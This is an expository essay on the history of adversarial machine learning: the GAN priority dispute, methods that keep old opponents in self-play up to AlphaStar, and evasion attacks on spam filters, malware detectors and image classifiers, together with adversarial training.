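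With photographs, "not in the set" and "made by the generator" almost always pick out the same images, because a generator almost never reproduces a training image pixel for pixel. The discriminator also sees the real images in their true proportions. Schmidhuber's reduction therefore gives a working GAN for images, but only because of this coincidence. In Goodfellow's game, the label records where an image came from, whatever it looks like.

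Letting *y* record the image's source could repair the reduction, but it would bring back the noisy television problem. If the generator is perfect, the same image is equally likely to come from either source, so the discriminator can only guess. The world model can learn nothing that would reduce its error, which is as large as the controller can make it. This is the goal of a GAN, but in a curious robot it would be the fault that Schmidhuber fixed in 1991 by rewarding the controller for the world model's progress. That reward would give a perfect generator nothing. Schmidhuber says that the problem does not arise in the GAN setting because the environment's answer is fixed for each image, which is true of the membership rule but not of a label that records the source.

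The restriction that introduces the real patterns is also more important than it appears in the table, because those patterns give the system all its information about what to imitate. Schmidhuber presents the restriction as a form of exploration, since reinforcement learners commonly take a random action in a fixed share of cases. But a random action comes from the learner's own repertoire, while the real patterns are sampled from a collection of photographs, which the general method of 1990 does not require.

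The reduction also does not provide the theorem about −log 4 or the proof of convergence. For networks trained by gradient descent, Schmidhuber points to a 2017 analysis by Sepp Hochreiter's group, which showed that GANs converge to locally stable equilibria if the two networks learn at suitably different speeds. He says the proof carries over directly to predictability minimization, an older method. He also expects work on GANs to improve the training of some older curiosity systems.

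### What the Montreal group knew

Goodfellow retold the story of the invention in an interview with Peter Bauman, *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025). He said the idea came from an argument at a farewell party in a Montreal bar, about two weeks before a conference deadline. Some fellow students wanted to train an image generator by checking statistics of its output, such as average brightness, correlations between pairs of pixels and products of all triplets. Goodfellow told them there were far too many triplets for the computer's memory, and suggested that a second neural network learn which features to check. They objected that training one network was hard enough without another inside the loop. He went home, adapted code from an earlier paper, and had recognisable digits within about an hour.

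He mentions no earlier adversarial system, though he says the ideas drew on the years everyone involved had spent on generative models. He was recalling, eleven years later, a night that made him famous, so his account can't settle much, and the papers are better evidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues mention neither Schmidhuber nor predictability minimization in the June 2014 draft. Their comparisons are to methods their own laboratory used. They compare the alternating training steps to a way of training Boltzmann machines (an older kind of generative network) that carries samples over from one step to the next. They also use Boltzmann machines to explain why the generator must not get too far ahead of the discriminator.

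A reviewer brought predictability minimization into the discussion. NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the GAN paper, has published the reviews. One anonymous reviewer called the idea "seemingly novel" and the paper "quite preliminary". Another wrote that the idea seemed to reverse predictability minimization, which Schmidhuber published in 1992. His method turned data into random-looking codes, while the new one turned random codes into data. "Should it perhaps be called 'inverse PM'?" the reviewer asked. The same reviewer noted that the two methods had similar drawbacks, including the need to keep the networks synchronized, and advised that the paper might not yet be strong enough to accept.

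In their reply, the authors said that the competition in predictability minimization was more qualitative than formal, because each network had its own objective. They also promised to include the citations the reviewer had asked for. The published version calls predictability minimization the most relevant earlier work on competing networks. Goodfellow and colleagues then list three differences:

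1. In a GAN, competition is the only training criterion, whereas in predictability minimization it merely keeps the units of a network independent while they do some other task.
2. In predictability minimization, the networks compete over whether a single number matches a prediction. In a GAN, one network's whole output, such as an image, becomes the other's input.
3. A GAN is a minimax game, while predictability minimization is an ordinary problem of minimising one objective.

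Schmidhuber rejects the first and third differences. He quotes a 1996 paper in which the code units "maximize essentially the same objective function the predictors try to minimize", and says that there was no other task. He is right about the papers he cites. The 2014 description may be based on the earliest versions of predictability minimization, some of which also trained a decoder to reconstruct the data or added a term to make the code units vary. The third difference is also weak because Goodfellow and colleagues themselves offer a version of their method in which the generator has a separate objective, the feature they had told the reviewer set predictability minimization apart.

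The second difference and the difference in purpose remain. Schmidhuber notes that one could have used predictability minimization to generate data by switching the independent code units on and off at random and running a decoder, but he adds that, to his knowledge, no paper on the method mentioned this.

### Other systems that came close

In 2010 Olli Niemitalo described a method on his blog for training neural networks to fill in missing data from its surroundings. Schmidhuber classes it as a conditional GAN, one whose generator receives some information about what to produce, and therefore dates GANs to "2010–2014". The method added no randomness, so its output could vary only if its input did. It is closer to the 2014 method than artificial curiosity is, because it aimed to produce data that a second network could not tell from real examples. The Montreal draft does not cite it.

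In 2013, Wei Li, Melvin Gauci and Roderich Groß proposed a method for working out the rules behind an animal's behaviour, which they later named Turing learning. It evolves two populations of programs together, one of models of the animal and the other of classifiers that try to tell the models from the real animal. A model scores well when classifiers mistake it for the animal. The online history *Intelligence is not Artificial* places this work directly before GANs because both have one side trying to fool the other. Like a GAN, Turing learning uses real data, imitations and learned classification, but it improves the models and classifiers by evolutionary search, so no error signal passes from a classifier to a model.

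Noise-contrastive estimation is the near-precursor that the Montreal group certainly knew. Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced it in 2010 as a way to fit a statistical model by training it to tell data from artificial noise. Its classifier has the form *p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)), where *p* is the model being fitted and *q* is the known distribution of the noise. The optimal GAN discriminator has the same form.

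If the noise in the weather example is fixed at 40% dry days and 60% wet ones, the best classifier again gives a dry day a ⅔ probability of being real and a wet day ¼, which are odds of 2 to 1 and 1 to 3. Multiplying these odds by the noise shares gives the true proportions, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for dry days and 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2 for wet ones. Only the classifier learns about the data, so Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka describe noise-contrastive estimation in *f-GAN* (2016) as a GAN with a fixed generator.

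The first Montreal draft already discusses noise-contrastive estimation and the problem with fixed noise. Once the model is roughly right about even a few of the variables, the noise is too easy to recognise and learning slows down. The published version adds that an already trained model can serve as the noise for the next one, and calls this an informal kind of competition. A generator that keeps learning removes the need to start again each time. A GAN also needs only samples, whereas noise-contrastive estimation requires a formula for the probability of each image under both the model and the noise.

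Goodfellow pursued this comparison in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014). He showed that a version of noise-contrastive estimation with a changing generator is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the model that makes the data most probable. No choice of discriminator gives a GAN's generator the same average learning signal. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), he explains that GANs and noise-contrastive estimation share a value function but train different players. The two methods are therefore closely related but distinct.

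### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Neither side has conceded. The GAN paper received a Test of Time Award at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) in 2024, and Bauman introduced Goodfellow as the inventor of GANs in November 2025. A profile by KAUST, the Saudi university where Schmidhuber is a professor, and a biography by the European Commission, both titled *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, say that he introduced the principles of GANs in 1990 and 1991. Their wording is so similar that they probably share a source and should count as one statement of his position.

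Some recent accounts support Schmidhuber on dates. *Five Months in Munich*, a June 2026 essay by the blogger akmaier, traces a "GAN-style adversarial system" to a technical report of 1990 and a peer-reviewed paper of August 1991. In September 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI appointed Schmidhuber chief scientific advisor, and its announcement, *The Next Frontier*, credits his 1991 techniques with underpinning much of the current AI boom. These are signs of his standing, but they add no evidence about what anyone in Montreal had read. The dates are hardly in question, but there is still disagreement about how much two methods must have in common for the earlier one to count as the invention of the later.

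### Lineage

Schmidhuber has a strong claim to have published the general scheme first. By 1991 he had published two systems in which one neural network learned by gradients to increase the error that another was reducing. But the claim depends on which systems count as examples of the scheme. Schmidhuber treats Samuel's self-play program and Daniel Hillis's evolving parasites of 1990 as different in kind, partly because they did not model data. His own artificial curiosity did not model a given collection of data either. If imitating such a collection is essential, Niemitalo's blog post has the best claim to have described the scheme first.

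Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to put the scheme to use. They built a working image generator with it, showed what the generator learns at equilibrium, and started the research that made the method important. Schmidhuber himself remarked that no paper on predictability minimization proposed using it to generate data, which supports their claim to first use.

There is no good evidence that GANs descend from either of Schmidhuber's systems. The groups shared no authors, the first draft cites neither system, and the paper compares GANs with Boltzmann machines and noise-contrastive estimation. The final version mentions predictability minimization because the reviewer asked about it. None of this rules out the influence of a half-remembered talk or conversation. Most probably, people trying to solve a problem in generative modelling rediscovered the two-network game independently, drawing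 in part on noise-contrastive estimation.

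## Keeping old opponents: a remedy found several times

Self-play ran smoothly for AlphaGo Zero, but two learners training against each other can also cycle through the same strategies, because each adapts to the other's latest strategy and forgets how to beat earlier ones. One remedy is to keep old opponents and continue training against them. Researchers in game theory, evolutionary computation, robot planning and deep learning have all proposed some form of this, some of them independently.

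### Replying to the whole record

Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors, and each plays the move that beats the other's last one. If both start with rock, both play paper in the second round, scissors in the third and rock again in the fourth. Each new move beats the one before, but the scissors from round three would lose to the rock from round one. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses this game to explain how a self-play program can keep beating its current opponent without making real progress.

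In a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation, George Brown proposed that each player reply to the average of all the opponent's past moves. He published the method in 1951 as fictitious play, a way to compute the value of a zero-sum game. The table follows two programs that use this method, both starting with rock. A move's score is the number of past moves it would have beaten, minus the number it would have lost to. The programs always make the same move, so one record covers both. When the top scores tie, they repeat their last move.

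| Round | Past rock, paper, scissors | Score of rock, paper, scissors | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | rock |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | paper |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | paper |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | paper |
| 5 | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | scissors |
| 6 | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | scissors |

The programs play scissors six times in a row, then rock nine times, then paper twelve times, and so on. They keep cycling through the three moves, but each run shifts the average less than the one before. After 64 rounds, the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 44%, 23% and 33%. After 361 rounds they are 38%, 29% and 33%, and after 1,396 rounds 36%, 31% and 33%. The shares are approaching the equilibrium of one third each. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge in this way in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves.

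Programs that reply only to the latest move also play each move a third of the time, but only because the game is symmetric. In the van example, a planner that follows this rule takes the coast road on half of all mornings, but the equilibrium requires a quarter. A disruptor that kept the coast road closed would then cause an average delay of 40 minutes instead of 30. Under fictitious play, the planner's average use of the coast road approaches the correct quarter, though its current move is still a single predictable choice. To play the equilibrium, a program has to keep its past strategies and pick among them at random.

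Robinson's guarantee doesn't extend to all games. Lloyd Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* that fictitious play can fail to converge when one player's gain is not the other's loss.

Fictitious play has also changed while keeping its name. Berger (2005) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's players took turns, so the second player's reply took account of the first player's latest move. Later writers had both players update at once, which is easier to analyse, and the original version disappeared from the literature after the mid-1960s. Berger proved in a few lines that the original converges in a large class of games where nobody had proved that the newer version does.

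### Hosts and parasites

Evolutionary computation improves a population of candidate solutions by discarding the worst and then copying, mixing and slightly altering the rest. Daniel Hillis used it to design sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that put a set of numbers in order. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. The shortest network then known for 16 numbers had 60 comparisons, and Hillis wanted to see how close evolution could get.

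*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reports that evolution alone found no sorting network with fewer than 65 comparisons. The population settled on a few imperfect networks, and most of the test cases became too easy to distinguish good networks from bad ones. Hillis then evolved the tests too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, and it scored a point for every case that the network at its location failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exploited it multiplied, and the networks had to change. With parasites, the best network had 61 comparisons. Hillis gave the networks a head start in runs both with and without parasites, by beginning each one with the 32 comparisons that most of the best known networks share.

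Such contests between evolving populations became known as competitive coevolution. They help when a learner gets stuck, but they can cause cycling and forgetting. Hillis wrote that the parasites kept the population "in a constant state of flux", and he described no archive of old tests. If a type of test died out, the networks could lose the ability to pass it.

In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew added an archive called the "hall of fame", which saves the best individual of each generation. New individuals compete against a sample of these old champions as well as against current opponents. Rosin and Belew tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, together with a method for picking a strong and varied set of opponents. In a later experiment with predators and prey, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano found that evolution produced a more robust arms race when individuals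 faced past champions as well as current opponents than when they faced only current ones.

A hall of fame stores champions but doesn't determine how much weight to give each one. In 2003, researchers in coevolution proposed a "Nash memory", which stores strategies with the probabilities for choosing among them. As the search finds better strategies, the mixture moves towards an equilibrium without slipping back. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended the method to games in which the two sides have different moves.

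### The double oracle algorithm

Also in 2003, the computer scientists McMahan, Gordon and Blum at Carnegie Mellon University found a similar method while working on a different problem. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, a robot has to cross a building while an adversary places cameras to watch it. This is a zero-sum game with a table like the one for the van, but far too large to write out. Two cameras and 100 possible positions give 4,950 columns, and each possible path adds a row.

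Their double oracle algorithm starts with one strategy for each side and solves that small game. It then finds each side's best reply to the solution from among all possible strategies, adds the two replies to the table, and solves the game again. It stops when neither side has a better reply outside the table.

In rock-paper-scissors, both sides start with rock, and the best reply is paper. In the game with only rock and paper, both sides choose paper, and the best reply is scissors. The third table contains the whole game, and its solution is to play each move exactly one third of the time. Fictitious play was still off by two percentage points after more than a thousand rounds.

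The algorithm always reaches an equilibrium, because in the worst case it adds every strategy to the table. It would then be slower than solving the whole game directly, so it saves time when most strategies never enter the table. This happened in the robot problem, where long detours were never worth considering. On a map of 135 by 113 squares with 92 possible camera placements, the direct method took 8,713 seconds and the double oracle algorithm took 18, though the direct method was short of memory. On the smallest map, where memory was not a problem, the direct method took 57 seconds and the double oracle algorithm took two.

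McMahan and his colleagues kept old strategies because they couldn't list all the possible ones, not to prevent cycling. Keeping them does prevent it, though, because a strategy that enters the table never leaves.

### Memory in GAN training

GANs can cycle in the same way. In the weather example, the generator switched between all dry days and all wet ones. In 2016 two papers proposed ways to give the networks a memory.

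*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) adds a penalty to each network's loss:

$$\left\lVert\theta-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\theta[i]\right\rVert^2$$

Here θ is the network's current weights and θ[*i*] is its weights at step *i*. The penalty, which the paper calls historical averaging, pulls the weights towards their average over training so far. In toy games where each player controls a single number, ordinary training went into long orbits without approaching the equilibrium, but training with the penalty found it. However, the method stores no old opponents, and averaging weights is different from averaging behaviour. If one network always plays rock and another always plays paper, a network with the average of their weights won't necessarily play each half the time.

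*Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) uses a method close to a hall of fame, but stores an opponent's past output rather than the opponent itself. A "refiner" network makes computer-generated images look more realistic, and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real photographs. A discriminator that sees only the latest images may forget the flaws in earlier ones, and the refiner can then reintroduce those flaws. To prevent this, half of the refined images in each training batch come from the current refiner and half from a fixed-size store of past images. New images then replace some of the stored ones at random.

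Two years later, Ge, Xia and colleagues applied fictitious play more literally in *Fictitious GAN* (2018), training each network against a mixture of the other's earlier versions. They proved that the average output of all the generators comes to match the data. As in rock-paper-scissors, the guarantee applies to the average, not to the latest generator.

### Response oracles and AlphaStar's league

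*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) brought several of these methods into one scheme called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here a neural network. PSRO starts with a policy that acts at random. In each round, it uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against a mixture of the policies it has kept, adds the new policy to the collection, and runs games between the policies to measure how well each does against the others.

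PSRO resembles different older methods depending on how it weights the kept opponents. If the newest opponent gets all the weight, each new policy is a reply only to the previous one, and the cycle returns. Equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the double oracle algorithm. But reinforcement learning finds only approximate best replies, so the exact guarantees proved in 1951 and 2003 no longer hold. The table of results also grows quickly, because each new policy has to play against every combination of kept policies.

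DeepMind's AlphaStar used a large pool of old opponents to learn StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time with limited information about each other. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how they trained 12 programs for 44 days in what they called a league. They regularly added frozen copies of the programs to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

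In ordinary fictitious self-play, a program would meet all of these players equally often, and most of the games would be easy wins. AlphaStar therefore met a frozen opponent *B* with probability

$$\frac{f(\mathbb{P}[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C} f(\mathbb{P}[A\text{ beats }C])},\qquad f(x)=(1-x)^p$$

where *A* is the learning program, the sum runs over all candidate opponents *C*, and *p* sets how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. Suppose that *p* is 1 and that *A* beats three old opponents in 90%, 70% and 40% of games. It will then play 10%, 30% and 60% of its games against them. An opponent that it always beats drops out, but comes back if *A* forgets how to beat it.

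The three main programs, one for each StarCraft race, played about half of their games this way and 35% against current versions of the main programs. Most of the remaining games were against old opponents they could no longer beat. The other nine programs were "exploiters", which looked for weaknesses in the main programs or in the league as a whole and did not have to be good all-round players.

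Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in smaller experiments. They measured forgetting by a program's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Win rate against the most troublesome past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Difficult past versions more often | 1,273 | 70% |
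| Half current version, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play almost matched the best rating but led to much more forgetting. A team that looked only at ratings would have seen little reason to keep old opponents. Giving them all equal weight greatly reduced forgetting but slowed learning, and the mixture avoided both problems. Adding the exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

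The league also shows how common cycles are in a complex game. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter, but only about 200 among the main programs alone. The finished programs ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but their opponents did not know whom they were facing, so they had little chance to study AlphaStar for weaknesses. Researchers later found that some uncommon strategies could beat it.

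### Language models in 2025 and 2026

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) keeps the PSRO loop but has a language model write each new policy as a human-readable computer program instead of training a neural network. The paper cites PSRO and AlphaStar, so it belongs to the game-theory line. An earlier survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), lists a framework that applies such methods to language models themselves, treating red teaming as a game between attacker and defender.

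Researchers in coevolution are still working on the original problem. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) lists cycling, forgetting and training collapse as common failures, and attributes many of them to the lack of a stable standard for measuring progress. An archive of old opponents can provide such a standard, but only if the archive keeps improving.

### Lineage

The citations show two main lines and one separate discovery.

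| Method | Earlier work on the list that it cites |
|---|---|
| Hillis's parasites (1990) | none |
| Hall of fame (1997) | Hillis |
| Double oracle (2003) | none |
| Historical averaging (2016) | fictitious play |
| PSRO (2017) | fictitious play, double oracle |
| AlphaStar's league (2019) | fictitious play, PSRO |

In the game-theory line, the later methods clearly descend from earlier ones. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* describes historical averaging as "loosely inspired by" fictitious play. It also traces label smoothing to the 1980s and says that others had recently rediscovered it, so its authors were paying attention to where methods came from. In the AlphaStar paper, Vinyals and colleagues cite Brown's 1951 paper and a 2015 paper that combined fictitious play with self-play. David Silver co-wrote both the 2015 paper and the AlphaStar paper, which strengthens the link.

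The evolutionary line of work probably began independently of game theory. Hillis cites work on biology and optimisation but no game theory, and he thanks the biologist Bill Hamilton, whose research on parasites and genetic diversity was his biological model. Rosin and Belew adopted his terms "host" and "parasite". Testing against a sample of old champions is close to fictitious play, but researchers introduced it to address a problem that had come up within coevolution. By the time of the Nash memory, researchers in this field were using game theory explicitly.

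The double oracle algorithm came from a third source. McMahan and colleagues present it as an extension of a method that Jacques Benders published in 1962 for breaking large optimisation problems into parts. They cite neither Brown nor any work on coevolution, and they kept old strategies for a different reason, so this was probably another independent rediscovery. The origin of the 2016 image store is less certain, because anyone who watched old flaws return would have thought of the argument for it, which is that the discriminator has no memory.

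Researchers connected these lines of work late and only in part. The AlphaStar paper cites no work on coevolution, although its exploiters do much the same job as Hillis's parasites, and Rosin and Belew had already looked for a better way to choose among old opponents in 1997. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) does cite the Nash memory paper, 23 years after it appeared. Researchers in at least three fields found the remedy independently. Deep learning methods then built on earlier work, mainly from game theory, and this influence is well documented.

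## Adversarial examples: from spam filters to deep networks to language models

In the methods described so far, one team usually builds both opponents, but a spam filter faces spammers its designers never meet, who keep changing their messages to get past it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model misclassify it. Spam researchers were studying such inputs by 2004, and researchers working on deep neural networks, which have many layers, encountered them in 2013. Both groups also learned that a defence can stop every known attack and still fail against an opponent who has studied it.

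### Spam filters in 2004

A simple spam filter gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. In the common type known as naive Bayes, the weight is

$$\text{weight}=\ln\frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

In this invented example, a spam filter gives a weight of about 3 to a word that is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. A word that occurs in 2% of spam and 15% of legitimate mail gets about −2. The filter blocks any message whose word weights total more than 4.

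| Word | Weight | Original message | Altered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| offer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| click | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Thursday | −2 | – | −2 |
| minutes | −1.5 | – | −1.5 |
| attached | −1 | – | −1 |
| **Total** | | **7 (blocked)** | **2.5 (delivered)** |

The message still contains the full sales pitch, and the three extra words can go at the bottom, where they don't have to make sense.

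Spammers were already disguising their messages to get past filters when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the contest as a game. The spammer gains 20 points for a delivered message and loses one point for each added word, so adding more than about 20 words isn't worthwhile. The filter's designer works out which disguise would lose the spammer the fewest points for each spam message. When a new message arrives, the filter identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one, and adds their probabilities to the evidence for blocking it.

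They tested this on a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the spammer added words, it missed all 481. The filter designed to account for this disguise missed 93, and it also let through the two legitimate messages that the ordinary filter had wrongly blocked. The model's spammer rarely sends undisguised spam, so a message that looks a little like plain spam is probably legitimate.

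This recovery depended on the spammer not expecting the filter to adapt, as Dalvi and colleagues openly assumed, so the new filter faced exactly the opponent it was designed for. They also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer learning a new approximation of the filter each time, and the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Words that looked innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that the filter began to treat them as evidence of spam. The spammer then dropped them and they looked innocent again, a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

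The spammer in this model also knew the filter's weights, which real spammers seldom do. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and let the spammer send test messages to see which ones got through. They proved that if the filter adds up weights for words, the spammer can use a manageable number of tests to find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

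In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested filters trained on mail from Hotmail users. Adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words to each message got half of the blocked spam through. If the spammer could test messages first, 30 words were enough. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Frequent retraining helped the filters, at least in early results.

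### Classifiers without fixed weights

A linear spam filter adds up a weight for each word, so an attacker who knows the weights can tell which words to add. In a nonlinear classifier, such as a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so there is no fixed list of words to add. Some researchers hoped this would protect nonlinear classifiers. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a program that detected malicious PDF files. Their strongest attack worked half the time against a linear version of the program but only 0.025% of the time against a nonlinear one. They credited the nonlinearity but admitted they had no rigorous explanation.

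Both men then joined a project that showed otherwise. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they had presented at a conference in 2013, describe evasion as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x}\;g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here *x*<sup>0</sup> is the original malicious file and *g* is the classifier's score, which is high for files that look malicious. The distance *d* measures how much the attacker has changed the file, up to a limit *d*<sub>max</sub>. The gradient of *g* shows which small change would lower the score fastest, and the attacker recalculates it after every step. For a linear classifier the gradient is the list of weights, so adding good words to spam is a special case of this attack.

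In the PDF experiments, the attacker could only add keywords, because removing material might break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well without access to the classifier. The attacker trained a substitute on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real classifier was trained on, and files that fooled the substitute usually fooled the real one.

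Biggio and colleagues' search at first stalled against neural networks, which made the networks seem much harder to fool. They traced this to flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero. When they also steered the search towards typical legitimate files, it no longer stalled and the networks failed as well. They had nearly mistaken a stalled attack for a strong defence, and researchers who defended image classifiers later made that mistake repeatedly.

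### Changes nobody can see

Three months after that conference, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in networks that recognise images. According to *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, the group was trying to understand what networks learn, not studying security. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently. They expected the object or its background to change noticeably, but the changes were almost invisible.

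The search worked on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried. They showed altered photographs that looked unchanged but that a leading network classified as ostriches. Random noise had much less effect. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right. It got none of the deliberately altered digits right, although these were easy to read.

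The altered images also fooled other networks. The group split 60,000 digits in half and trained separate networks on each half. They altered test images to fool a network trained on one half, then enlarged the changes somewhat. These images fooled a network trained on the other half 43% of the time, while random noise of the same size caused errors in under 3% of cases. The weakness therefore could not be just an accident of one network's training.

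A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple arithmetic explanation. Suppose a linear model has *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, and an attacker moves each input by ε in the harmful direction. The score then shifts by ε*mn*. With ε = 0.01 and *m* = 0.5, the score shifts by about 4 for an image of 784 pixels and by 750 for a colour photograph with 150,000 inputs. Each change is too small to see, but their effects add up. Neural networks behave enough like linear models for the same thing to happen. Adding "good words" to get past a spam filter works by the same arithmetic, but here the attacker makes a small change to every pixel instead of adding words.

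### Did the field begin in 2014?

Many papers date the study of adversarial examples from 2014, when Szegedy's paper appeared at a conference. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. They point to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005, a 2006 classification of attacks on machine learning in general, and a 2007 NIPS workshop on the subject. Researchers knew before 2010 that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and were already working on defenses. Biggio and Roli add that deep-learning researchers also rediscovered earlier methods, including attacks through a substitute model and attacks that take many small gradient steps.

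Biggio led the 2013 work, so he has an interest in an early starting date, as Schmidhuber does in the dispute over GANs. But the reference lists support him. Szegedy and colleagues cite 13 works, none of them on spam or security. The closest idea they mention is hard-negative mining, the computer vision practice of retraining a detector on examples it gets wrong. The 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues doesn't cite the spam or security work either.

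Missing citations alone are weak evidence, but the old results had not reached deep learning researchers either. Goodfellow and his co-authors write that the cause of adversarial examples had been "a mystery", and that people had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They had to point out that linear classifiers have the same problem. The spam papers were almost entirely about this problem, so anyone who had read them would have known.

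The older researchers don't say that anyone took their ideas either. Biggio (2025), in *Wild Patterns*, a talk that shares its main title with the survey, describes adversarial examples as "independently re-discovered". The survey also uses "parallel discovery", which fits the gradient attack better because the two papers appeared only months apart.

The deep-learning work added attacks that were hard to see. The altered photographs looked normal, whereas a spam message with extra words looks odd to anyone who reads to the end. Biggio's group had shown that an attack could transfer to a classifier of the same type trained on different data, but Szegedy's group showed it for networks with different designs as well. They also found the weakness in a setting with no attacker, so it was a discovery about what networks learn.

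Biggio and Roli object that the invisible changes misled people about how attackers behave. A criminal disguising malware has no reason to make the smallest possible change and would rather make a larger one that fools the detector with confidence. Tests that look only for minimal changes can therefore make a system seem safer than it is.

### Adversarial training

The obvious countermeasure is to train the model on adversarial examples. Szegedy's group tried this in 2013 with a pool of altered digits, replacing a random part of the pool with new ones as training went on. Three years later, another group used a similar store of old images for GAN training. Goodfellow's group found a faster way to make adversarial examples, and training on them reduced a network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The group noted that the procedure could be described as learning to play "an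 adversarial game".

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote out that game in full:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and *L* the loss. The attacker picks the change δ that raises the loss most, from a set *S* of permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss, so the two are playing a zero-sum game.

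Suppose two linear models both classify an image correctly, A by a margin of 6 and B by a margin of 4. The absolute values of A's weights add up to 40, and those of B's add up to 10. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.2, A's margin can fall by 0.2 × 40 = 8, to −2, which makes A misclassify the image. B's margin can fall by only 2, to 2, so B still classifies it correctly. Ordinary training would favour A, but the minimax problem favours B, which has a smaller margin on the original image but withstands the attack.

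A deep network has no such simple formula for the worst change, so Mądry and colleagues searched for it by taking many small gradient steps from a random starting point. They restarted the search from up to 100,000 different points and kept reaching almost the same loss, which suggested that this kind of search would not find a much worse change. When the permitted changes were large, networks trained against a cruder, one-step attack learned to withstand it but still failed against the many-step one.

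The team traced this type of problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 published on minimising the maximum risk, and to robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that seeks decisions that hold up in the worst case. They did not cite Dalvi, Lowd and Meek, or Biggio. They also did not mention Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis, who in 2006 had trained classifiers by minimax against an opponent that deletes features, and also tested them on handwritten digits.

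On digits, their network classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it classified 45.8% correctly when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, down from 95.2% with ordinary training. By 2024 a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had raised accuracy under attack to about 74%, with the same limit on changes. That is real progress, but it is still well below the nearly perfect accuracy of ordinary classifiers on unaltered photographs, and the limit covers only one narrow kind of change.

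### Testing against an opponent who knows the defence

Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The equivalent in machine learning is adaptive evaluation, in which the tester studies a defence and designs attacks specifically against it.

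It is needed because of the "max" in the minimax problem. A defence is judged by its result against the worst permitted change, but a test tries only some of the changes. If an attack succeeds, the defence has failed, but if it doesn't, a better attack might. Unlike the result of a Go game, the verdict depends on how hard the tester has searched for attacks, and the tester is often the person who invented the defence.

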